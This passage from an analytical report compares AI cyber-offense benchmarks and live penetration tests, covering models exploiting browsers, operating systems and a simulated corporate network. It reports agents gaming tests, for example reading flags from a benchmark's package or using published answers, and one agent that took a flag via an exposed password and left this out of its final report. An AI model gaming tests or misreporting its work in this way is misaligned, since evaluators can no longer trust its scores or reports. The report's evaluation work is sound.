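OpenAI has since retired CVE-Bench because scores were too close to the maximum. High scores on it don't show that models can break into most web applications from outside. OpenAI's security experts consider the CVE-Bench flaws relatively straightforward, and in the academic benchmark AgentCyberRange, the newer GPT-5.5 solved only about a sixth of the web tasks when it had just the address.

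None of the automated tests that replaced CVE-Bench in the Astra card measures outside attacks on web applications. OpenAI had explained in February that it considers web application flaws less important for large-scale harm than operating system flaws. This is a reasonable priority for a company worried about catastrophes, but it leaves owners of ordinary websites with less information about new models that is relevant to them.

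### Tests that start from a known flaw

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the agent much more information at the start than CVE-Bench does. The agent gets a short description of a known flaw and the project's source code from before its developers fixed it. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, typically crashing the program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for approved security work, scored 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. CyberGym has about 1,500 tasks, so chance alone could produce a gap of two points.

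ExploitGym tests whether an agent can go beyond crashing a program and take control of it, which is usually what an attacker wants. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Berkeley directed the research collaboration that produced it. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. From these, it has to build an exploit that runs its own commands on a remote copy of the program and retrieves a flag, with no credit for partial progress. A separate AI judge then checks that the agent used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

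In the simple model where an agent reaches, guesses and then proves a flaw, ExploitGym does the first two steps for the agent and measures only the third. Suppose an agent exploits 42% of the flaws in this setting, but would reach and recognise only 10% of them from outside. If its success at exploiting a flaw were independent of its success at reaching and recognising it, the agent would exploit about 4% of the flaws from outside. The 10% is a made-up figure, and ExploitGym doesn't measure how often agents reach and recognise flaws from outside.

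ExploitGym scores also depend heavily on who runs the test. On its 898 challenges, the benchmark's developers counted 157 working exploits from Anthropic's Mythos Preview (17%) and 120 from GPT-5.5 (13%). Machine Heart reports that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 was 25.95%, which matches 233 exploits, nearly twice the developers' count. A different harness, more time or different grading could all have contributed to the difference.

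ExploitGym has also changed. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%. For the Astra card, OpenAI used an updated 869-challenge version of the benchmark that keeps the agent offline and stops it from installing extra software. If OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Cyber on that version, the stricter conditions may explain its lower score.

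ExploitBench gives the agent even more information. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description, the developers' fix, and the program before and after the fix. OpenAI scores 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary commands, and combines the steps achieved in five attempts. An agent that achieved only the first half of the steps for every flaw would score 50% without completing any exploits.

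OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspects that the models remembered some of these flaws, so it built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra's score on this version is 39.0% in the announcement and 31.5% in a later appendix to the system card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits on its runs. The newer version counts only full exploits, so the lower scores reflect stricter scoring as well as unfamiliar flaws.

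These tests are relevant to outside attacks on targets that run outdated open-source software. The attacker can download the code and the published fix, work out the flaw on their own computer, and contact the target only once the exploit works. ExploitBench supplies almost exactly these materials. But a company that wrote its own web application hasn't published the code or the fixes, so an attacker would have to start from a much earlier stage. The types of flaws also differ. ExploitGym's targets are C and C++ programs, V8, and the Linux kernel, where most flaws involve misuse of memory. A model could be excellent at exploiting these flaws and still overlook a missing permission check in a bank's customer portal.

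### Unknown flaws in available code

Some tests give the agent the source code and require it to search for flaws. SEC-bench Pro includes 183 flaws in V8 and its Firefox equivalent, both open-source. The agent must find a flaw and produce an input that triggers it. Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader sometimes misjudged which flaw an input had triggered, so it added a second agent to check the cause. OpenAI's scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those from the public grader.

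OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is closer to a full white-box test with live access. It has 22 targets similar to software that OpenAI uses internally, such as programs that open files or control access to the internet. The agent gets the source code and an isolated copy of the target to attack, and it has to retrieve a flag. All but one of the flaws were zero-days in the ordinary sense, so the model can't have read about those. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

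The gap between the two models is six points on SEC-bench Pro and 41 on Sandbox Bench, although the code was available in both. The difficulty of the targets and the amount of work required after finding the flaw probably affect the size of the gap. An agent that triggers a flaw passes SEC-bench Pro, but on Sandbox Bench it must also build an exploit that gets the flag.

OpenAI's staff also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, with ready-to-run versions of both, and asked it to break in. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the staff then noticed that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the exploit to the public release in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating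 system within 12 hours. These results show what a model can do with source code and plenty of computing power, but not how much the code helped, because OpenAI didn't report a run without it.

Anthropic's April 2026 account of Mythos Preview is also mainly about open-source software. Anthropic's researchers gave the agent a project's code and a running copy in an isolated environment, and asked it to find and prove a flaw. The agent found serious flaws that had been in well-known projects for decades. As with MAPTA's discoveries in open-source projects, there is no miss rate to compare with another model's.

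OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) introduced a model of the same name, a version of Astra trained to find and prove vulnerabilities for approved security researchers. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 42.4% for Astra. OpenAI's researchers also used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated highly severe. Firefox is open-source, and earlier models had already searched it, so these discoveries are good evidence of progress at reading code but much weaker evidence of progress at attacking websites from outside.

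### Programs without source code

Much commercial software is distributed only as a compiled program, a file of processor instructions that lacks most of the names and comments explaining the source code. Testing such a program falls between white-box and black-box testing, because the agent doesn't have the source code but can still study the file.

The agent can turn a compiled program's instructions into a more readable form, run the program under a tool that shows its memory, and repeat an experiment thousands of times on its own computer without the owner noticing. But the owner of a remote web service can record every request, slow the agent down or block it. In the bank example, an agent with the compiled portal could work out a list of all 200 functions without having to find them from outside.

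SRE-Bench measures how well models understand compiled programs. It has 262 files made from 19 programs that its developers wrote privately so that no model could have seen them in training. An agent solves a challenge only if it meets all six objectives. Astra solved 88.0% of challenges in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most objectives concern what a program does, not whether it has a security flaw. Understanding a program is useful for finding flaws, but a high score doesn't measure how well an agent finds them.

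Anthropic's researchers first had Mythos Preview use this skill to reconstruct approximate source code from a compiled program. They then gave the agent both the reconstruction and the original file and asked it to look for flaws. They reported finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. Keeping source code private therefore protects a program less once customers have a copy. Zhang and colleagues' paired Android test supports this, since agents did almost as well with only the application file.

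An agent may also obtain a compiled program during an attack, so a test that begins as black-box can stop being one. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, a server inside a simulated company network ran a modified program. The agent had to notice this, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it against the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI told them the relevant locations in memory, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without help.

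### FrontierCyber

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built its FrontierCyber benchmark from real, current software and devices with their normal defences and no planted flaws. The agent gets a goal that Irregular can check, such as running a command outside a restricted environment, but no hint about where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the first published results, in which Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges.

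Irregular doesn't classify the challenges by whether the agent has source code, and the examples it describes vary:

- **A restricted software environment.** Sol started from the project's public source code. It noticed a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the test began and that the installed version didn't yet contain.
- **A phone.** Sol downloaded compiled components from the device and analysed them to find a way for one app to read another's files.
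- **An open-source database.** The flaw lets someone with a restricted, read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimates that finding and exploiting it would take an experienced person several days.

The first example shows how access to code can help someone attack a system they don't control. The developers added the fix to the public code, which helped Sol find the flaw, and Sol completed its exploit five hours later. Users couldn't install the fix until the developers released a new version, four days after adding it to the code. For most of those four days, an attacker who could do what Sol did would have had a working exploit against every installed copy.

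By September 2026, the benchmark had grown to 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 (38%) and Sol 34 (15%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Sol's rate on the earlier set was under 10%, so the two sets differ in difficulty, and only the newer figures allow a fair comparison between the models.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
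| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the easy and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular's predictions of difficulty therefore don't match these models' results. One possible reason is that some targets that seem hard to a human expert have public source code, while some easier ones don't. Separate results for each type of access would show whether this is the case.

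Astra's discoveries included a flaw that lets someone without an account read and change data in a widely used cloud database. An attacker could use such a flaw from the internet, regardless of how the agent found it. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular ran these tests in cooperation with OpenAI, which cites them in its system card, although the results do little to help OpenAI reassure the public about its models.

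### The UK institute's simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can take over whole networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder simulation with stronger defences and no planted way in. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

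The simulated company does sensitive commercial research and has separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The agent started on a computer connected to the network, without login details, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network. AISI gave it only this goal and kept it off the internet, so it couldn't download source code or look up published exploits. In these respects, Zero Energy is the closest recent test to a black-box attack.

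GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, while an unrelated technical problem cut off its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a 78% chance of success in each run would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so a true success rate a little below 80% is still plausible for GPT-6.2 Astra.

But the agents didn't start where AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in the network's router let them pretend to be computers inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* says AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise. The results therefore show what an agent can do without source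 code once it is inside a network, but not whether it could have got in from the internet.

Other conditions made the attack easier. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so anyone monitoring the network would have many hours to notice either attack.

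Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI plans to correct the error and test agents separately from outside and inside the network. The outside test would measure the part of the attack that matters most for internet-facing systems.

### Comparing the order of the models

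The table lists the tests in this section. The score for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. GPT-6 Sol is weaker than GPT-6 Astra and is a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Source code | Running target | What counts as success | Latest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, OpenAI's version (retired) | No | Yes | Any of eight effects on the application | GPT-5.3-Codex 90%, GPT-5.2-Codex 87% |
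| CyberGym | Yes, with a description of the flaw | Copy for trying inputs | An input that triggers the flaw | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.5 81.8% |
| ExploitGym | Yes, with a description and a triggering input | Yes | Running commands through the intended flaw | GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, GPT-6 Sol 22.1%, Claude Opus 5 22.0% |
| ExploitBench | Yes, with the fix | Copies before and after the fix | Average share of 16 steps | GPT-6 Astra 100%, GPT-6 Sol 81.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, Claude Opus 5 70% |
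| SEC-bench Pro | Publicly available | Copies for checking inputs | An input that triggers the flaw | GPT-6 Astra 85.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%, GPT-6 Sol 66.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Yes | Yes | Retrieving a flag | GPT-6 Astra 10 of 22, GPT-5.6 Sol 1, GPT-6 Sol 1 |
| SRE-Bench | No, but the compiled program | The program itself | Meeting all six objectives | GPT-6 Astra 88.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.9%, Claude Opus 5 12.5% |
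| FrontierCyber | Depends on the target | Yes | Reaching a fixed goal | GPT-6 Astra 86 of 226, GPT-5.6 Sol 34 |
| Zero Energy | No | Yes, from inside the network | Control of the research network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on every test that reports both, whether or not the agent has the code. This is consistent with one general ability explaining most of the results, at least when one model is much stronger than the other. It may not hold for models of similar strength, whose ranking could depend on differences in particular skills.

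The size of Astra's lead varies greatly, but withholding the code may not be the reason, because a long task can turn a small difference in reliability into a large difference in success. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 82% of runs, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in only 12%. Zero Energy is a very long task, so Astra's complete success and the other model's complete failure would be possible even if withholding the code affected both models equally.

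GPT-6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench but lower on ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro. The agents had access to the code in all three, so the difference between black-box and white-box testing can't explain the reversal. OpenAI attributes the ExploitGym result to the budget, saying that GPT-6 Sol did better at similar numbers of output tokens but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher score by using many more. XBOW's rankings changed with the budget in much the same way.

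Claude Opus 5's score is 89% of GPT-5.6 Sol's on ExploitBench and 73% on ExploitGym, but only 22% on SRE-Bench, where it doesn't have the source code. A particular weakness with compiled programs could explain this pattern, but so could refusals or a harness that suits OpenAI's models better. OpenAI published all these scores and has an interest in its own models scoring higher. In the Android test, with only the application file, Opus 5 did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol despite its refusals. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the SRE-Bench result, because Android applications are usually easier to turn back into readable code than programs written in C.

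Mythos Preview may benefit more than GPT-5.5 from reading code. Given the code and a known flaw, it produced 31% more exploits than GPT-5.5 in the original ExploitGym tests, while XBOW found the two models fairly close when it compared them by number of actions. But the two tests also used different targets, harnesses and budgets, and any of these could have changed the gap.

No test in the table compares models from different companies when they have neither the source code nor a compiled program. OpenAI's version of CVE-Bench, the FrontierCyber results and Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test models from other companies, and could provide this comparison by running them on the version of Zero Energy that starts outside the network.

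## How the tests themselves can mislead

A gap between black-box and white-box scores can come from the test itself rather than from whether the agent could see the source code. Models may have memorized published flaws, and agents sometimes obtain the flag, the string that counts as proof of success, without exploiting anything. Several studies have checked for these problems by examining training dates, graders and the logs of individual runs.

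### Memory of published flaws

A test is contaminated if the model's training data included the security flaws it is meant to find, or write-ups of them. The model may recognise an open-source project from its code in a white-box test, but in a black-box test it would have to do so from the project's pages, for example from a product name.

In ExploitBench, the white-box test of known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the description and fix for a flaw from 2023. OpenAI found that the model failed to exploit that flaw but recalled a different one, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites "contamination concerns" as the reason for building the newer version of the test.

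The fall from 100% to 39.0% that OpenAI reported could have causes other than memory. On the original version, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. The newer score seems to be an average over attempts, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw and its attempts were independent, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61⁵) at least once in five attempts. Agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same flaws, so the real figure would be lower, but the change in scoring could still explain a large part of the fall. The newer version also requires exploits against official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws it includes may not allow full control.

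Evidence from hacking competitions is also mixed. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested three older models on public challenges from past competitions and on new ones from five live competitions. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones, though the new ones may have been harder. When the researchers told two of the models not to use anything they remembered about the old challenges, the number solved fell from 49 of 360 to 35. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

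Other studies found little sign of memorised answers. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the file names from a public code benchmark and asked which files were vulnerable. The models were right 50–52% of the time, no better than guessing. An agent also separated real flaws from false alarms well in code from 10 to 12 months after its model's training data ended. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models made reasoning errors about as often on new flaws as on old ones. But neither study rules out that a model recognises a project and knows what kind of flaw to expect. Peng and colleagues point out that hiding a target's name doesn't remove what a model has learned about exploiting it.

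Memory of known flaws can raise an agent's black-box score more than its white-box score, even though the agent is more likely to recognise a project when it has the code. Suppose that, without using memory, an agent would find 80% of the flaws with the code and 30% without it. Suppose it also remembers 40% of the flaws when it sees the code and 20% when it sees only the site. Memory would then raise its white-box score by 8 points, to 88%, and its black-box score by 14 points, to 44%. With these starting scores, the white-box score would gain more only if the agent remembered more than 3.5 times as many flaws with the code as without it.

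Internet access adds to the problem, as it did when Claude searched for write-ups in Escape's test. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent a search tool, its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers. In one, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, found much less of this in its own tests on Cybench, another set of challenges, where at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating.

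### How agents get the flag

ProjectDiscovery, which sells the agent Neo, published an audit of black-box runs in August 2026. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar describes running general-purpose models on 54 usable targets from the Argus benchmark, giving them no code or hints, and then reading the logs to see what the agents had done.

In 46 of the 54 failures Koyalwar counts, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish the exploit. The agent failed to discover the flaw in only one. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because it left a single character unencoded in its request. Another read the right server name in a configuration file but then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. Koyalwar doesn't describe the other seven failures or explain which runs the total covers.

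These results suggest that agents without the code have more trouble proving flaws than finding them, at least on Argus. Each Argus target is built around a planted flaw or chain of flaws, so its flaws are probably easier to find than those on a large commercial site.

The successes were also less clear than the solve rate suggests. In half of them, the agent didn't follow the path the designers intended. Some of these agents found a different but genuine exploit, which a customer would want to know about. But six targets returned the flag without exploitation, one of them after an ordinary purchase. In one run, an agent already had a working SQL injection when it found an exposed password. It used the password to get the flag and didn't mention this in its final report.

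ProjectDiscovery benefits if customers distrust simple model scores, and Koyalwar's article leaves most of the underlying data to a conference talk. However, a larger academic study, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), found similar problems. It examined 1,435 runs by six models on 240 challenges, including web applications, compiled programs and cryptography puzzles. Depending on the benchmark, the logs showed a real exploit behind only 62–87% of the flags.

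Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17.4–22.6% and changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. This count may be too strict, because it seems to give no credit for 115 flags that the models worked out by reasoning without carrying out an attack. Human reviewers concluded that models had recalled only nine of more than a thousand flags from memory.

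Graders can give wrong results even when the targets are sound. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that agents could pass some tasks by contacting a forbidden server themselves instead of making the web application do it. In other tasks, the grader counted an attack as successful if a particular command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. Fixing the second problem lowered success rates by up to 32.5%, though part of that drop may be because the task became harder, since agents now have to extract specific data. Graders can also be too strict. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes simpler graders that reject valid proofs.

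An agent can also alter a live target during a run, so the next agent faces an easier, harder or impossible test. ProjectDiscovery found that a single run altered about nine of the 60 Argus targets, for example when an agent changed the administrator's password.

None of these problems affects a source-code audit, which has no running target and no flag. They can affect any test with live access, but they probably raise black-box scores more, because an agent that can't find the intended flaw is more likely to try something else. Koyalwar saw agents attack the test equipment most often on tasks that had no solution. In a source-code audit, a model can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* identifies eight types of such errors.

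### Incomplete answer keys

A flag can also hide how much an agent found. One of XBOW's public challenges has a single flag, but researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities in it for *From Controlled to the Wild*, a May 2026 paper whose authors mostly work at the security company Ethiack. They propose scoring an agent's whole report instead:

1. Experts list the known flaws in the target.
2. A language model compares each of the agent's findings with the list and marks every plausible match.
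3. An algorithm pairs findings with flaws so that each flaw counts only once. Extra reports of the same flaw count as duplicates, and findings with no match count as false positives.
4. Experts periodically review the unmatched findings and add any real flaws to the list. The researchers then score the earlier runs again.

The third step stops an agent from improving its score by reporting the same flaw more than once. The model chosen for the matching made about one mistake when checked against 50 findings that experts had judged.

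The fourth step can change a score considerably. Suppose an agent reports 50 findings, of which 35 are on the list, 10 are real but missing from it, and 5 are wrong. Its precision is 70% before the review and 90% after it.

The list of known flaws used to score agents can favour black-box or white-box agents, depending on who made it and how. If testers compiled it from outside, without seeing the code, it will leave out flaws visible only in the code, and white-box agents will seem to report more false positives than they do. If auditors compiled it from the code, it may include flaws that nobody can reach from outside, which makes black-box agents seem to miss more.

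### Chance and cost

The Ethiack team tried its method on three web applications with 108 known flaws. All tests were black-box, with three runs per setup. The table shows results for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three harnesses. It gives recall and F1 as differences from Strix, an open-source testing agent.

| Harness | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | 95.4% | – | – |
| Claude Code | 81.2% | 18.8 points higher | 16.8 points higher |
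| PentAGI | 69.7% | 17.3 points higher | 12.4 points higher |

With only three runs, even large differences are uncertain. Claude Code's precision was 11.5 points higher than PentAGI's, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. The paper therefore recommends reporting the average, the spread between runs and the size of the difference relative to that spread. It also warns that providers can change a model without notice, so researchers should run the versions they compare at about the same time.

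Differences between runs probably matter more in black-box tests, because an agent's early choices determine which parts of the application it sees. This fits David and Gervais's results, in which using three independent agents instead of one helped more when the agents didn't have the code.

More runs also cost more, and the extra false positives can outweigh the extra discoveries. On some targets, merging three runs of PentAGI with Sonnet gave a lower F1 than the average single run. On one target, Claude Code's false positives kept rising late in a run while its discoveries levelled off. So the budget affects precision as well as the number of flaws found. To save money, the paper suggests testing small changes on a few targets whose past results closely match those of the full set, and rerunning the full set from time to time.

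### False positives from code alone

An agent with only the code has to show that a visitor's input can reach the suspicious line without being made harmless on the way. To rule out a flaw there, it has to check every route to that line. If the safeguard is outside the code, the agent can't tell by reading whether the line is safe.

*RealVuln* (2026), a code-only test built from 26 public Python projects, includes 120 pieces of safe code that look dangerous, which lets researchers measure how often models wrongly flag such code. These also partly protect against contamination, because memorising that a file contains a flaw doesn't help a model judge the safe code in the same file.

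False positives distort results most in source-code audits, especially when a study counts only the flaws found. Access to the running application removes them only if the harness requires proof of each finding. In the Ethiack tests, the agents could have tested every suspected flaw this way, but about 5–30% of Sonnet's findings still matched no known flaw.

### The harness in a black-box score

In those tests, changing the harness could affect F1 more than changing the model. Sonnet's F1 was 16.8 points higher in Claude Code than in Strix, while within PentAGI it was 10.1 points higher than GPT-5.4's.

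In a black-box test, the harness sends the requests, keeps the agent logged in, controls how much of a long reply the model sees and stores what the agent has already tried. If the harness drops a login or cuts off an error message, the model may miss a flaw that it would have recognised. In a white-box test where the model judges a single function, it needs almost none of this support, so its score depends less on the harness.

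In Koyalwar's comparison of open and closed models, the open models together solved 52 of the 54 targets and the closed ones 48. Changes to his harness moved the results by more than those four targets, so he concluded that he couldn't measure a difference between the two groups.

The harness matters in white-box tests too if the agent has to build an exploit. *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 took full control through one of the benchmark's V8 flaws when it ran in its developer's tool, but not in the neutral harness that the researchers used for every model. A fair comparison of black-box and white-box testing therefore needs the same harness in both, and that harness shouldn't be designed mainly for reading code or mainly for testing live sites.

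### What a report must state

CAISI encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed the logs when they publish results. Readers who want to compare a black-box score with a white-box score need that and the following:

- **Targets.** Whether both tests used the same flaws in the same versions, and whether those flaws were public before the model's training data ended.
- **Access.** Whether the agent had the source code, the live application, user accounts, documentation or the internet in each test.
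- **Harness.** The exact model, tools and instructions, and the dates of the runs.
- **Budget.** The limit on actions, tokens, time or money, the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
- **Success.** What the agent had to prove, what checked it, and how many successes came from shortcuts.
- **Answer key.** How the evaluators compiled the list of known flaws and what they did with findings that weren't on it.
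- **Errors.** The number of false positives and duplicates in each test.
- **Exclusions.** How the score treats refusals, crashes and broken targets.

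## Live systems: authorised tests and attacks

Researchers who build a benchmark decide whether the agent sees the source code, but on the internet that depends on who wrote the software. The code of a bank's customer portal is usually private, so an outsider can only probe the running site. But the portal also relies on a web server, a database and many libraries, and anyone can download the source code of any that are open source. An attacker may therefore face both a black-box and a white-box problem on the same website.

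### Who can see the code

In Transmit Security's *Will Cybercriminals Use Mythos-Class Models Against Black-Box Web Applications?*, Mickey Boodaei, who runs a security company, explains why black-box ability matters. He argues that companies shouldn't respond to AI agents by hiding their code more carefully, because most attackers never had it. Boodaei admits not having the code is a serious handicap, but thinks a capable agent can still learn a great deal from how an application behaves.

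Boodaei expects the biggest change to be in the number of targets. A human expert can examine only so many applications. An attacker with many agents could have cheap ones map a large number of sites, pass anything unusual to a stronger model and leave people to review the best leads. Even agents much weaker than an expert would then examine some companies too small to be worth the expert's time. Boodaei has a commercial interest in this warning and offers no measurements of his own, but few people would dispute that most companies keep their applications' code private.

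Attackers can prepare an exploit on their own copy of an open-source component before they contact the target, so they don't have to start with the target's private code. A flaw in a common component also exposes more targets than a flaw in one bank's portal, because it affects every site that uses the component.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie give a further reason to expect this in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which includes popular web frameworks, the major browsers and the Linux kernel. They are probably weakest on unusual software such as regional banking systems. Schneier and Lie don't measure this, and they add that an attacker who knows the field well could make up for the model's weakness.

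The two arguments apply to different targets:

| Target | What an outsider can study in advance | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own web application | Its behaviour and the code that runs in the browser | Black-box test |
| An open-source application or component | All of its code and past fixes | White-box test with live access |
| A commercial product that customers install | Often a compiled copy | Test on compiled programs |
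| A known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed | The public description and often the fix | Test that starts from a known flaw |
| Wrong settings and exposed passwords | Whatever the owner has left visible | Black-box test of the live system |

An attacker who doesn't care which victim they hit has good reason to start with common software components, but one who wants a particular bank's records may find those components up to date and have to attack the bank's own portal.

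Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, cite industry reports that most real breaches involve live systems, which attackers enter through stolen credentials, combinations of wrong settings, deceptive messages to staff and unpatched flaws. None of these methods requires an agent to find an unknown flaw, with or without the code.

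### Aikido's customer tests

Aikido sells penetration tests by AI agents, and its customers choose whether to share their source code. Brown's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* summarises the company's records of more than 1,000 tests. White-box tests found seven times as many high and critical flaws as grey-box tests, and needed 15 agent launches per finding compared with 31.

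These two figures are hard to reconcile because Brown's summary gives no raw counts. If both kinds of test had launched the same number of agents, the white-box tests would have produced about 2.1 times as many findings (31 / 15). To produce seven times as many severe findings, they would also have needed a share of severe findings 3.4 times as large, 3.4 times as many launches, or some combination of the two. If Aikido ran more agents in its white-box tests, part of the sevenfold difference would reflect that extra effort.

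Customers' choices about which code to share may explain another part of the difference. For example, they might share the code of large, new applications and withhold it for older ones that they had already tested several times. If the applications with shared code had 3.5 times as many severe flaws, and access to the code doubled the share of severe flaws that agents found, the white-box tests would find seven times as many. In David and Gervais's controlled comparison, which used the same programs in both settings, access to the code roughly doubled the number of validated findings.

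The cost comparison is also uncertain. Brown describes 15 launches against 31 as half the agent cost per finding, but the cost of a launch varies. An agent that reads a large codebase may use many more tokens than one that only sends requests.

Brown also describes flaws in access control and login logic as “invisible without source code”. But in the same summary, Brown reports that white-box tests gave five times deeper coverage of access control and three times deeper coverage of login logic, which implies that grey-box tests covered both to some extent. In the David and Gervais study, agents without the code found the missing permission check in the account service almost as often as agents that had it.

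Aikido benefits when customers share their code, because it can then offer automatic fixes as well as tests. Its records are still useful evidence that having the code helps on real commercial applications, not only on benchmarks, but not of how much it helps. The comparison is also between white-box and grey-box tests, so it doesn't measure what an outsider with no inside information would find.

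### Agents and professionals on a university network

Lin and colleagues ran the most detailed public comparison of agents and people on a live network. Ten security professionals and several AI agents tested a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Seven of the 12 sections were open to the internet, and the other five required a private connection. All participants received an account with a student's permissions, so this was a grey-box test.

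The researchers built a harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives jobs to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. They ran it once with GPT-5 alone and once with a mixture of models, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They counted only the first ten hours of each run, to match the people's working time.

A finding earned points for how hard it was to discover and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. If a participant confirmed a flaw but didn't exploit it, the researchers subtracted a fifth of the points for exploit difficulty instead of adding the full amount. The table shows the two best people and all the agents that found anything.

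| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

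Scoring by severity alone would have moved the person who finished fourth overall into first place, but ARTEMIS with mixed models would still have come second.

GPT-5 finished seventh, eleventh or last depending on the harness. Three other agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo got stuck during reconnaissance. ARTEMIS used the same models as Claude Code and MAPTA but never refused, so the harness and its instructions probably explain the refusals.

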